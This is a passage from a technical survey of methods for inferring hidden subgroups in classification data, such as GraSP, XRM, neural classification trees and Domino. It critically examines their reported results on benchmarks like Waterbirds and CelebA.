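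A colour cast over the whole image is harder to detect from heatmaps, because it affects the same pixels as every other feature. For example, if one hospital's microscope images of tissue are pinker than another's, a classifier that uses the tint and one that uses the shape of the cells may both assign relevance to the cells. Delzer and Bender note that relevance in deeper layers can separate such overlapping features, but ExMap clusters heatmaps of the pixels. Gram matrices suit this bias better because they record colour and texture directly.

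ExMap's result on coloured digits, where worst-group accuracy rose from 39.6% to 72.5%, does not necessarily contradict this, because the digits are pure red or pure green. A red digit has nothing in the green channel, so all of its relevance falls in the red channel, and a heatmap that keeps the channels separate can reveal the colour. A tint over a photograph changes the balance between the channels without emptying any of them, so it would show up much more faintly in the heatmap.

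## Clustering by gradients when the data contains outliers: GraSP

GEORGE and other methods that look for hard examples can mistake mislabelled or corrupted data for a minority group. GraSP (Gradient Space Partitioning), introduced in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022), is meant for such data. It clusters the gradients of a standard classifier's loss, using an algorithm that can leave outliers unclustered. The paper uses the clusters both to train with group DRO and to select the model. These clusters matched the annotated groups better than clusters of features did, but the evidence that the method handles outliers is weak, partly because some of the published figures appear to be wrong.

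### Why outliers look like a minority group

Minority examples and outliers both tend to have high loss, but training should give the minority more weight and the outliers none. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to every misclassified example, including outliers. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) found that training on the hardest part of the data worked poorly and unstably on large real-world tasks, and identified outliers as one cause. Its method therefore drops the examples with the highest loss. Zeng and colleagues point out that this removes the minority whenever its loss is higher than that of the outliers.

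If 2% of the labels in the Waterbirds training set were flipped, about 70 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird", more than the 55 real waterbirds on land. A classifier that relies on the background would get both sets wrong, so most of the apparent minority would be labelling errors.

Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* that 10% label noise was enough to impair methods that focus on high-loss examples. Label noise remains a problem even when the groups are known. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO with true group labels fell from 90.6% to 72.9% on Waterbirds with 10% label noise, and to 52.2% with 30%.

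### The gradient of one example's loss

The gradient of an example's loss is a list with one number per model parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss on that example changes as the parameter increases:

$$f_i = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

For logistic regression, the gradient has a simple form. The model computes a score s = w·x + b from the features x and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−s) that the label y is 1. The loss is −log p if y is 1 and −log(1 − p) if y is 0. In both cases its derivative with respect to the score is p − y, the prediction error. The score in turn changes at rate x with the weights w and at rate 1 with the bias b, so

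$$\nabla_{(w,b)}\, \ell = (p - y)\begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The gradient is therefore the feature vector multiplied by the error, with the error as an extra entry. The last layer of a neural network works the same way. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) shows that the dot product of two examples' last-layer gradients equals the dot product of their errors times the dot product of their features.

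Zeng and colleagues' synthetic data illustrates why this helps. Each class consists of five equally large clusters of points with two features. Four clusters form the majority group and one forms the minority. The second feature has the same distribution in both classes, so the best logistic regression uses only the first. It gives the correct class a probability of about 0.8 for majority points and 0.2 for minority points. For class 0, ignoring the spread within clusters, the gradients are:

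| Group | Features | Error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | (1, 1) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |
| Majority | (1, 2) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.4, 0.2) |
| Majority | (1, 3) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) |
| Majority | (1, 5) | 0.2 | (0.2, 1.0, 0.2) |
| Minority | (0, 4) | 0.8 | (0.0, 3.2, 0.8) |

In feature space, the minority is 1.4 from the nearest majority clusters, while the majority spans a distance of 4. K-means with two clusters would split the majority in half and group the minority with one half. In gradient space, the majority clusters are within 0.8 of one another, and the minority is 2.3 from the nearest one.

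Gradients help when the groups lie close together but the classifier does much worse on one of them. They cannot separate groups that the features do not distinguish at all, because two examples with the same features and label have the same gradient. Minority examples that the classifier gets right are also mixed in with the majority, because their gradients are near zero. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that gradients also hide any subgroups within the correctly classified majority.

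GraSP subtracts the average gradient of the class from each gradient and measures the distance between the results by angle, from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. Hard examples have larger gradients, which pull the average towards them and leave the majority and the minority on opposite sides of it. In the example above, the majority clusters are at most 0.35 apart by this measure, and the minority is at least 1.7 from each of them.

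### Finding dense regions with DBSCAN

Both k-means and Gaussian mixtures assign every example to a cluster. GraSP instead uses DBSCAN, which Ester, Kriegel and colleagues (1996) introduced in *A Density-Based Algorithm for Discovering Clusters in Large Spatial Databases with Noise*. It has two settings, a radius ε and a count m, and works as follows:

1. Mark an example as a core example if at least m others lie within ε of it.
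2. Start a cluster from any core example and add everything within ε of it.
3. Whenever an added example is itself a core example, add everything within ε of that one too, until the cluster stops growing.
4. Start again from a core example that has no cluster yet, until none is left.

An example that lies within ε of a core example but is not a core example itself joins the cluster without extending it. *DBSCAN Revisited, Revisited* (2017) calls such examples border points and uses "noise" for examples that belong to no cluster. The number of clusters follows from ε and m, so nobody has to choose it in advance.

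GraSP runs DBSCAN separately on each class and discards the points labelled as noise before training with group DRO. To choose the settings without group labels, Zeng and colleagues tried five radii and six minimum point counts for each class and kept the combination with the best silhouette score. The silhouette score doesn't specify how to treat noise points. Leaving them out raises the score of settings that discard hard-to-cluster examples, while treating them as one more cluster lowers the score of settings that correctly find scattered outliers.

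### How well the inferred groups match

Zeng and colleagues measure the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often the two partitions agree on whether a pair of examples belongs together, corrected for chance. Identical partitions score 1, and random ones score about 0.

Besides the synthetic data and Waterbirds, they used two real datasets. COMPAS has 7,214 records for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, grouped by race and sex. CivilComments contains online comments labeled toxic or not, grouped by whether they mention certain identities. To make the versions with outliers, they flipped 5% of the synthetic labels and 2% of the Waterbirds labels, and blurred or otherwise altered another 3% of the Waterbirds images.

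| Dataset | EIIL | GEORGE | DBSCAN on features | GraSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −0.01 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Synthetic, with outliers | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Waterbirds | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Waterbirds, with outliers | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| CivilComments | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

GraSP scored highest on every dataset. Its use of gradients seems to matter more than its use of DBSCAN, since k-means on Waterbirds scored 0.39 with features and 0.72 with gradients.

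However, a high index does not necessarily mean that the clusters isolate the minority. Under the definition in Zeng and colleagues' appendix, which compares partitions of the whole dataset, treating each class as one group would score 0.87 on the Waterbirds training set, higher than GraSP's 0.75. On the synthetic data it would score about 0.68, almost the same as GraSP. The index depends mostly on large groups. In the Waterbirds training set, 91% of pairs that share a group are two landbirds on land, and only 0.02% are two waterbirds on land. Cluster precision and recall for the minority would be much more informative, but Zeng and colleagues do not report them.

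The Waterbirds figures are also weak evidence about the effect of outliers. GraSP's index is 0.7453 with and without them, and the index for features is 0.0418 in both cases. Changing 5% of the images should have altered at least the last digits, so the two rows may not come from separate runs. In the abstract of a 2023 NeurIPS workshop version, Zeng and colleagues claim only better worst-group performance and no longer claim better group identification.

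### Selecting the model with the learned groups

Zeng and colleagues also used the learned groups on the validation data to choose hyperparameters for group DRO. In a second experiment they made these choices with true validation groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data:

| Dataset | Standard training | GEORGE | GraSP, learned groups select | GraSP, true groups select | Group DRO with true groups |
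|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 66.7% | 53.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Synthetic, with outliers | 53.3% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Waterbirds | 60.8% | 75.2% | 68.5% | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| COMPAS | 47.1% | 44.2% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 46.3% |
| CivilComments | 46.6% | 59.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 69.4% |

The table leaves out Waterbirds with outliers because GraSP's published figures for it, 67.98% worst-group and 90.04% average accuracy, are the same as its figures for CivilComments. GEORGE's figures are also the same for both datasets. The repeated figures probably belong to CivilComments, since the other methods that improved on standard training without group labels had average accuracies above 96% on Waterbirds with outliers. Only the synthetic data can therefore be used to compare results with and without added outliers. All the worst-group accuracies on that data are multiples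 of one fifteenth, which suggests that the worst group had 15 test examples. On the clean data, GraSP would then have classified 12 of the 15 correctly, and standard training 10.

The best evidence for GraSP comes from CivilComments, where it beat standard training by 21 points and came within 1.4 points of group DRO with true groups, although its adjusted Rand index was only 0.26. Some of the gain may come from model selection rather than training, because the standard models were selected by overall validation performance. The COMPAS results are weak evidence either way, since even true groups did not help there.

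On Waterbirds, GraSP scored 4.2 points lower when selection used learned groups instead of true groups. That gap includes the effect of worse DBSCAN settings, because the true labels also helped to choose those settings. But even with selection by true groups, GraSP was 14 points below group DRO with true groups, so most of its shortfall comes from the groups it used in training. The adjusted Rand index is evidently a poor guide to how useful the groups are, since GEORGE scored 6.7 points higher than GraSP with a far lower index, and EIIL scored slightly higher than GraSP (69.2%) with an index near zero.

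Zeng and colleagues report no pseudo-worst-group accuracies. Such estimates would probably be too low, because a cluster of large gradients consists mainly of the standard classifier's mistakes, much like the mistake set in Just Train Twice. A later classifier would also be evaluated on an unusually hard sample of the minority group.

### Wrong labels can form clusters too

GraSP grew out of a master's thesis by Jung (2022), *Gradient Subgroup Scanning for Distributionally and Outlier Robust Models*, which assumes that gradients are similar within a group and more random among outliers. This assumption is plausible for images damaged in different ways, but less so for wrong labels. If the classifier relies on the background, landbirds on land mislabeled "waterbird" and real waterbirds on land both have errors close to −1. Their gradients then differ only as much as their features do, and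 if the features mostly encode the background, the two sets will form one dense cluster.

Wang and colleagues found such clusters when they applied k-means to influence embeddings, which are gradients rescaled to reflect how training examples affect the loss on test examples. One cluster contained 139 news items, of which the classifier got only 3% right. Nearly all were labelled "science/technology" but classified as "business". Many were about technology companies, so Wang and colleagues suspect the labels are wrong. In a benchmark with planted failures, their method found groups with noisy labels more precisely than groups with an unstable feature, on all three kinds of data. Gradient clusters can therefore be useful for finding labelling errors, but a developer has to look at the examples to know which kind of problem a cluster represents.

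Oh and colleagues propose using the classifier's uncertainty instead of its loss. A typical landbird with the wrong label gets a confident prediction, so its loss is high but its uncertainty is low. A minority example with conflicting cues should get an uncertain prediction. They prove for a simple linear model that wrong labels are no more common among the most uncertain examples than in the data as a whole, but are more common among high-loss examples. Neural networks can memorise wrong labels and be overconfident about minority examples, so the method needs special training to prevent both.

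### When DBSCAN discards the minority

A real minority group can also be too small or too scattered to form a dense region. The Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land, and Zeng and colleagues searched values of m from 10 to 100. When m is 70 or 100, these birds cannot form their own cluster, because none of them has enough neighbours from its own group. When m is 50, they can form one only if almost all of them lie within ε of a single bird. GraSP treats any that don't join another cluster as noise and removes them from training.

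Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, go further and use outlying gradients to identify training examples that harm the model. A few scattered minority examples could have outlying gradients just as mislabelled examples do.

For validation, discarding a minority group as noise is worse than diluting it. The class in the earlier example has 475 majority examples at 98% accuracy and 25 minority examples at 40%. If DBSCAN discards the 25 as noise, the lowest cluster accuracy is about 98%, which is even more misleading than the class average of 95.1%. A developer could guard against this by also measuring accuracy on the discarded examples. Low accuracy would be a reason to inspect them, although wrong labels alone could also cause it.

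Zeng and colleagues do not report how many examples of each group GraSP discarded. They varied ε over 13 values and m over eight on Waterbirds, and found that the adjusted Rand index and worst-group accuracy were fairly stable. The stability of the index is not very reassuring, because the 56 waterbirds on land hardly affect it. Accuracy also held up at m = 100, where those birds are too few to form their own cluster, so GraSP's 8-point gain over standard training on Waterbirds may not depend on finding that group.

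## Groups drawn from the model's mistakes instead of clusters: XRM and neural classification trees

GEORGE and GraSP cluster quantities that largely reflect how badly a classifier does on each example. Other methods skip the clustering and use the mistakes themselves. They train a model that relies on the unstable feature, then split each class into the examples this model gets right and those it gets wrong. A task with two classes therefore has four pseudo-groups, and nobody has to choose a number of clusters. Whether these groups are useful depends largely on how many of the mistakes belong to the minority.

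### The minority's share of the mistakes

Garg and colleagues derive this share for a task with two classes. Let r, the strength of the correlation, be the share of examples whose unstable feature matches their label, and let e be the rate at which the first model's predictions differ from that feature.

- In a majority example, the unstable feature points to the right class. The model is wrong only when it departs from the feature, so these mistakes make up er of all examples.
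- In a minority example, the feature points to the wrong class. The model is wrong whenever it follows the feature, so these mistakes make up (1 − e)(1 − r) of all examples.

The minority's share of the mistakes is therefore

$$\frac{(1-e)(1-r)}{e\,r + (1-e)(1-r)}$$

Suppose r is 0.95, as in Waterbirds. If e is 0.02, the minority makes up 0.049 / 0.068, or 72%, of the mistakes. If e is 0.2, it makes up 0.040 / 0.230, or 17%. Recall falls much less, from 98% to 80%, because the model still gets most of the minority wrong. The minority makes up more than half of the mistakes only if e is below 1 − r, which is 5% here.

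Garg and colleagues use 0.02 as their example for Waterbirds, which looks optimistic. Their first model classified 18.6% of its worst group correctly, and every correct prediction in a minority group goes against the background.

*Just Train Twice* reports the make-up of its mistake set, which allows a check on real data. It gives each group's enrichment, which is the group's share of the mistakes divided by its share of the training set. The other two columns are calculated from these figures and the training counts.

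| Group | Enrichment | Share of the mistakes | Share of the group misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 15.92 | 19% | 88% |
| Waterbirds on water | 2.40 | 53% | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 6.97 | 27% | 37% |
| Landbirds on land | 0.02 | 1% | 0.1% |

The formula is accurate for waterbirds. The model's prediction disagreed with the background in about 13% of examples in both groups. From that rate, the formula predicts that 27% of misclassified waterbirds are on land, and the actual share was about 26%.

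For landbirds, its assumption of a single rate e fails. The model got 63% of landbirds on water right but made almost no mistakes on landbirds on land, so about 95% of the misclassified landbirds belonged to the minority. The precision of the groups therefore depends heavily on how rarely the model fails on the majority. *Just Train Twice* attributes the many mistakes on waterbirds on water to class imbalance, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. The same problem was worse on CelebA, where blond women made up about three quarters of the mistakes. Only about 11% of the misclassified blond faces were men, a smaller share than in GEORGE's cluster.

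Another experiment in the paper replaced every mistake with a random training example from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86%. The mix of groups therefore matters more for training than the individual examples do. But the individual examples matter a great deal when measuring accuracy, because misclassified examples are usually harder than the rest of their group.

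### XRM: mistakes on held-out examples

A model's mistakes on its own training data depend on when training stops, because a network that trains for long enough memorises the exceptions. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this on Waterbirds. With groups from an earlier kind of method, worst-group accuracy peaked at 79% when the first model stopped at the right moment, and fell to 68% without early stopping. Finding that moment normally requires human group labels.

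XRM (cross-risk minimisation) avoids this by testing each training example on a network that did not train on it:

1. Assign each training example at random to one of two networks, called twins. Each twin trains only on its own half, with a loss that gives the classes equal weight.
2. At every training step, run each twin on the other twin's half. Where a prediction contradicts the label, replace the label with the prediction, with a probability that rises with the twin's confidence.
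3. Repeat this with several hyperparameter settings, and keep the twins with the most changed labels at the end.
4. Within each class, put the examples that either twin misclassifies in one group and the rest in another. Do the same for the validation data.

If a twin gives its predicted class a probability p, and there are n classes, the probability of changing the label in step 2 is

$$\left(p - \frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{n}{n-1}$$

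With two classes, this probability is 2p − 1, so the label never changes when the twin's confidence is 50% and changes with probability 0.8 when it is 90%.

Step 2 deliberately makes the twins less accurate on minority examples. A standard network gets about 62% of the worst Waterbirds group right, so without this step most of that group would end up among the easy examples. If one twin confidently classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, the other twin trains on that photograph with the label "landbird", which strengthens its reliance on the background. Ideally, the twins classify every majority example correctly and every minority example incorrectly, which corresponds to e = 0 in Garg and colleagues' formula.

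Annotating the validation set requires only its class labels and running each twin on it once. Neither twin trained on these examples, so neither can avoid mistakes on them by having memorised their labels.

Step 3 is more questionable because it assumes that many changed labels indicate strong reliance on the unstable feature. Twins that fail for other reasons also change many labels, and Pezeshki and colleagues had to discard a few settings in which the twins misclassified an entire class. Mislabeled examples also cause confident held-out mistakes, so *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) removes outliers from the mistake set. On Waterbirds, at least, the choice of setting mattered little. The setting with the most changed labels led to 87.3% worst-group accuracy, and quite different settings came close.

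In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) limit memorisation in another way, by training a network without labels and then fitting only a linear classifier on its features. The linear classifier has too little capacity to memorise many exceptions. They use its predicted class in place of the unstable feature in both training and validation. With two classes, this is the same as splitting examples by whether the prediction is right, but with more classes it also separates mistakes by which wrong class the model chose.

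### XRM groups compared with human groups

Pezeshki and colleagues trained classifiers with group DRO on three kinds of groups, using the same kind for training and for model selection. Their worst-group accuracies on test data, averaged over ten runs, always refer to the human groups:

| Dataset | Class labels only | Human groups | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
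| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Coloured digits | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |
| MetaShift (images) | 72.5% | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| ImageNetBG (images) | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Average | 61.6% | 70.1% | 78.1% |

XRM's eight-point lead over human groups comes entirely from the coloured digits. Without them, human groups average 80.1% and XRM groups 79.5%.

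The comparison on the coloured digits is not very meaningful, because the human "groups" there are two settings, one where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time and one where it agrees 90% of the time. A classifier that uses only colour does well in both, so minimising the loss on the worse one does not discourage relying on colour. XRM instead separated the digits whose colour disagrees with their label. Still, matching human groups on the other datasets without any group labels is a strong result.

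Other training methods benefited less from XRM groups. One method, which discards examples until all groups are equally large, reached 77.7% on Waterbirds with XRM groups, compared with 87.1% with human-annotated groups. On CivilComments, it reached 44.6% with XRM groups, compared with 65.4% with class labels only.

Results on PACS again show that groups can be useful without matching the annotated ones. The dataset contains art, cartoons, sketches and photographs of seven kinds of object. Pezeshki and colleagues held out the photographs and pooled the other three styles. The normalised mutual information between XRM's groups and those styles was 0.37 for houses, between 0.13 and 0.32 for five other classes, and zero for dogs, which XRM put in a single group. Yet a method that trains on several settings at once scored 77.3% in the worst held-out style with XRM groups, 77.7% with the true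 styles and 71.6% with random groups.

Lin and colleagues' theorem also applies to XRM. Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on four versions of the coloured digits. In the two versions where shape was stable, XRM with group DRO reached 71% and 82%, compared with 37% and 67% for standard training. In the two where colour was stable, it reached 40% and 57%, compared with 75% and 85% for standard training.

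### Changing only the validation groups

In the table above, the training groups change along with the validation groups, so the results don't show how well XRM groups work for selection alone. Pezeshki and colleagues also tested standard training, which uses no training groups, so only the validation groups used for selection differ. Averaged over the seven datasets, worst-group accuracy was 58.3% with class labels, 60.1% with XRM groups and 60.8% with human groups.

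The differences are small, probably because few of the standard models were good enough to be worth selecting. On CivilComments, XRM groups were worse for selection (64.7%) than class labels (67.2%) or human groups (74.0%), and the results varied widely between runs.

Ghaznavi and Asadollahzadeh provide a better test, because their models vary more in robustness. Their method, EVaLS, retrains the last layer of a standard classifier on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples. It uses EIIL to divide each class of the validation data into two groups, then uses the worst of these groups to choose how many examples to retrain on. They compared this with choosing by human groups:

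| Dataset | Inferred groups select | Human groups select |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| CelebA | 85.3% | 84.6% |
| UrbanCars | 82.1% | 83.5% |

All three differences are small compared with the spread between runs. CelebA is the most convincing case because its validation set is skewed. But the range of candidates was fairly narrow, since every one had already been retrained on data with an increased share of minority examples.

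The approach needs a feature that predicts the label. On datasets with such a feature, the two inferred groups of a class differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points in their share of minority examples. The difference was only 0.8 points in the minority class of CivilComments, where the identities mentioned in a comment predict toxicity only weakly, and 1.1 and 1.9 points in two classes of MultiNLI. Ghaznavi and Asadollahzadeh therefore do not use inferred groups on these two datasets.

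### Neural classification trees

Most methods use the split between right and wrong predictions only during development, but Garg and colleagues build it into the classifier. Their method, the neural classification tree, first trains a network for only one to three passes through the data. It then splits each class into an easy branch, for the training examples the network got right, and a hard branch, for the others. The network gets a new output for each branch, such as "hard waterbird", and trains to predict the branch as well as the class. The method can then split the branches again. For a new image, the output with the highest score gives both a class and a branch.

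The outputs for the hard branches have an extra layer, because examples with conflicting features need a more complex classifier. During the second and third stages, the network also keeps training on the previous stage's task so it can still make the broader distinctions. Without this continued training, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell by 17.6 points.

The trees reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. On Waterbirds test images, they sent 82.2% of landbirds on water and 74.4% of waterbirds on land to the hard branches, and about 90% of birds in the majority groups to the easy branches.

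Garg and colleagues use pseudo-worst-group accuracy to choose checkpoints and to decide how many times to split. They stop splitting when this accuracy falls below its previous best by more than sampling noise would explain. By their definition, each validation example belongs to the pseudo-group of the branch that the tree predicts for it, regardless of its true class. The accuracy of "hard blond" would then be the share of faces sent to that branch that really are blond. A blond man whom the tree classifies as not blond would instead lower the accuracy of a not-blond branch, and only slightly, because that branch contains thousands of faces.

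The 70.2% that Garg and colleagues report for CelebA does not fit this definition. After the second stage, the tree was 88.2% accurate overall and at least 86.1% accurate on every group. Since only about 15% of the faces are blond, most of its mistakes must be non-blond faces that it classifies as blond. If it does about as well on validation data, at most 57% of the faces in the two blond branches are blond, so the lowest branch accuracy cannot be higher than 57%. Garg and colleagues may have grouped the images by true class instead, which is also what a developer should do to estimate worst-group accuracy.

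### Correct rankings, wrong levels

Garg and colleagues tested directly whether pseudo-worst-group accuracy tracks the true value. For each training run, they computed the rank correlation between the pseudo value on validation data and the true worst-group accuracy on held-out data, over all checkpoints of the second and third stages. The table averages this over five runs, and also compares the two accuracies after the second stage:

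| Dataset | Rank correlation | Pseudo-worst-group accuracy, validation | True worst-group accuracy, test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.92 | 70.2% | 86.1% | −15.9 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.90 | 79.2% | 72.3% | +6.9 |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 82.1% | 87.8% | −5.7 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.71 | AUROC only | AUROC only | |
| Undersampled MNIST | 0.43 | 78.1% | 94.4% | −16.3 |

The rankings are good on three datasets and fair on the skin lesion dataset, but the levels are unreliable. CelebA has the best rank correlation but nearly the worst error in level. A developer who trusted that level might reject a good model.

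The estimates are too low on three datasets and too high on Coloured MNIST, so a fixed correction would not help. We would expect low estimates if the hard groups contain the hardest members of each class. In Coloured MNIST, each of five classes appears in five colours, so there are 25 annotated groups but only ten branches. Each hard branch merges four colours, which can hide poor accuracy on one of them. On the skin lesions, the proxy was also too high after the third stage, with an AUROC of 0.945 compared with 0.881 for the biopsy cases.

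The proxy was more useful for deciding whether to split again. Between the second and third stages, both the proxy and true worst-group accuracy fell on all four datasets with accuracy figures. On CelebA, the proxy fell by 4.5 points and true worst-group accuracy by 4.1. On the other three datasets, the changes were small compared with the variation between runs.

The method clearly fails on Undersampled MNIST, the digit task with few 8s. Garg and colleagues suggest that the 8s may be too easy to classify for the method to work. The first model already got 80.8% of its worst group right, compared with 18.6% on Waterbirds, 23.7% on CelebA and 0% on Coloured MNIST, so its mistakes contain much less information about the minority.

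The number of groups may also affect the correlation, which is lowest on undersampled MNIST and the skin lesions, the only two datasets with three annotated groups. The tree still makes four branches, so one of them corresponds to no group. On MNIST, this is the hard branch for 0–4, which contains leftover majority examples. If that branch has the lowest accuracy, the proxy will reflect its accuracy rather than accuracy on the 8s.

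These correlations measure how well the proxy ranks checkpoints within a training run, not how well it ranks different methods. Ranking checkpoints within a run can be easy, because the early part of each stage trains only the new outputs. Trees that trained only these outputs reached just 42.3% on Waterbirds and 45.2% on CelebA, and almost any score that improves with training would rank such checkpoints below later ones. Garg and colleagues do not report the correlation for average or worst-class accuracy, so it is unclear how much the pseudo-groups add. They also used the proxy to tune hyperparameters over 50 to 100 trials per dataset, which gives the search many chances to pick settings whose proxy scores are misleadingly high.

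### Splitting by the nearest class centre

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, split each class with an even simpler rule. They average the features of each class to get its centre, then find the centre nearest to each example. Examples nearest to their own class's centre form the presumed majority, and the others form the presumed minority. This is still a split by mistakes, because assigning each example to the nearest centre is a simple form of classification. An average cannot memorise exceptions, so there is no need to choose when to stop training.

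They prove that the split works in a simplified setting, provided that the unstable feature is strong enough. The label y is +1 or −1, and so is the unstable attribute a, which equals y with probability r. Each example has a stable feature y, an unstable feature Ba and some noise, where B is the size of the unstable feature relative to the stable one. The centre of class y then has the unstable feature (2r − 1)By and the stable feature y. Subtracting the squared distance to the other class's centre from the squared distance to the example's own centre gives

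$$d = -4\left[1 + (2r-1)B^2\,a y\right]$$

For the majority, ay is 1, so d is negative and the example is always nearer to its own centre. For the minority, ay is −1, and the example is nearer to the wrong centre only if

$$(2r-1)B^2 > 1$$

The unstable feature has to be only about 5% larger than the stable one if r is 0.95, and about 41% larger if r is 0.75. If r is 0.5, as in the balanced Waterbirds validation set, no size is large enough. A developer who wants to split a balanced validation set this way should therefore take the centres from the skewed training data.

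If every example in a class is nearest to its own centre, Li and colleagues conclude that the unstable feature is too weak and drop the class from the step that uses the groups. GEORGE can invent a hidden group where none exists, and this check avoids that. But on real data, one blurred or mislabelled example may be enough to keep a class. When the groups are used for validation, dropping a class also leaves the developer with no estimate for its minority, even though the classifier may still rely somewhat on the weaker feature. Li and colleagues acknowledge that weaker biases may limit the method.

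Li and colleagues use the groups to find features that do not depend on the unstable attribute, and to retrain the classifier on a balanced sample. This gave 91.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 84.3% on CelebA. Random groups gave 74.0% on Waterbirds, close to the 72.6% from standard training, so the inferred groups contain useful information. However, they report results for the last checkpoint of each run, so their experiments do not test the groups as a way to select models. *ProME* (2026), which also infers its training groups from distances to class prototypes, still uses human validation groups to select models.

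### Mistakes compared with clusters

Splitting examples by a model's mistakes is simpler than clustering them, and often faster. On the same hardware, training a neural classification tree on CelebA took 42 minutes, while GEORGE took 337. The split also relates directly to accuracy, because every example in a hard group is one that some model got wrong.

Groups inferred from a model's mistakes can reveal failures that human labels miss. Ghaznavi and Asadollahzadeh built images with a photograph of a vehicle or an animal in the top half and a digit or a piece of clothing in the bottom half. The bottom object's type and colour were both unstable features, but the human groups covered only its type. When colour agreed with the label 95% of the time, selection by inferred groups gave 51.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 48.5% for the incomplete human groups. Both results were poor compared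 with the roughly 77% achieved by retraining the last layer with labels for both features.

Splitting by mistakes also puts all the examples the model misclassifies in a class into one group. If the model fails for two unrelated reasons, the developer sees only one hard group with one accuracy. Clustering can separate such failures, and a developer can look through each cluster for a common trait.

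Developers also cannot use the groups to evaluate the model that produced them. To measure how badly a standard classifier fails, they need to form the groups with a different model, such as XRM's twins. Even then, the estimate of the classifier's accuracy will probably be too low, because two networks trained on similar data tend to fail on the same examples.

Finally, a minority group may not consist mostly of mistakes. In the skin-lesion data, a classifier gets many benign images right even when they have no coloured patch. Garg and colleagues' tree sent only 47.3% of the benign images without a patch to the hard branch. GEORGE's merged clusters contained more than 97% of them, because the network represents images without a patch differently from those with one, whether or not it classifies them correctly.

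## Do inferred groups find the real failures? Tests with known answers

Most of the evidence comes from a few datasets, such as Waterbirds and CelebA, whose failing groups researchers already knew. A more demanding test is to train many classifiers that each fail on a different known group, and count how many of them a method recovers. Two teams ran such tests in 2022. The best method recovered 36% of the failures in one test and 88% in the other. The results differ partly because the teams defined recovery differently and partly because the second test used much simpler images.

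### Domino and 1,235 constructed failures

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case has a dataset, a classifier and at least one group on which the classifier does badly. They created the failing groups in three ways:

- Rare groups: one subclass makes up only 1% to 10% of its class.
- Correlation groups: the label correlates with another attribute, and the classifier fails where the usual link is broken.
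- Mislabelled groups: 1% to 30% of the labels in one subclass are wrong.

The correlation groups are the most like the minority groups in Waterbirds.

A real classifier may also fail on groups that nobody planted, and a method that found those instead would unfairly score zero. To avoid this, Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated classifiers that make only random mistakes outside the planted group.

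Their own method, Domino, starts from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, or from similar networks for the medical data. It fits a Gaussian mixture to each example's embedding z, true label y and predicted label ŷ together. How well an example fits cluster j depends on

$$P(z \mid j)\; P(y \mid j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat{y} \mid j)^{\gamma}$$

If γ is 0, Domino clusters images by content alone. A larger γ makes each cluster more uniform in its type of mistake, so that one cluster might contain only false alarms. This also pushes the accuracy of each cluster towards 0% or 100%, so a Domino cluster can point to a failing group, but the cluster's accuracy is a poor estimate of the classifier's accuracy on that group.

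To score a method, Eyuboglu and colleagues take the ten examples that fit a cluster best and measure what share of them belongs to the planted group. This is lenient, because ten correct examples are enough even if the group contains thousands. Even by this measure, Domino identified only 36% of the planted groups, and earlier methods identified no more than 23%.

The results depended on the kind of failure. On photographs, clustering CLIP embeddings gave nearly 15 points higher precision among the top ten examples than clustering the classifier's own activations. The gap was much smaller for correlation groups, and on chest X-rays the classifier's activations were competitive for these groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that a classifier that relies on a correlated attribute probably encodes it. This supports clustering a classifier's own features to find failures caused by unstable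 features, but the method is poor at finding other failures.

In another test, several clustering methods used the same embeddings. On rare and mislabelled groups in photographs, Domino's mixture model had a precision of 0.64, about twice that of GEORGE. On correlation groups, it did worse than a simple baseline that sorts examples only by their true and predicted class. This second result is good evidence for methods that split examples by a model's mistakes, at least when an unstable feature causes the failure.

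### SpotCheck, where every failure is known

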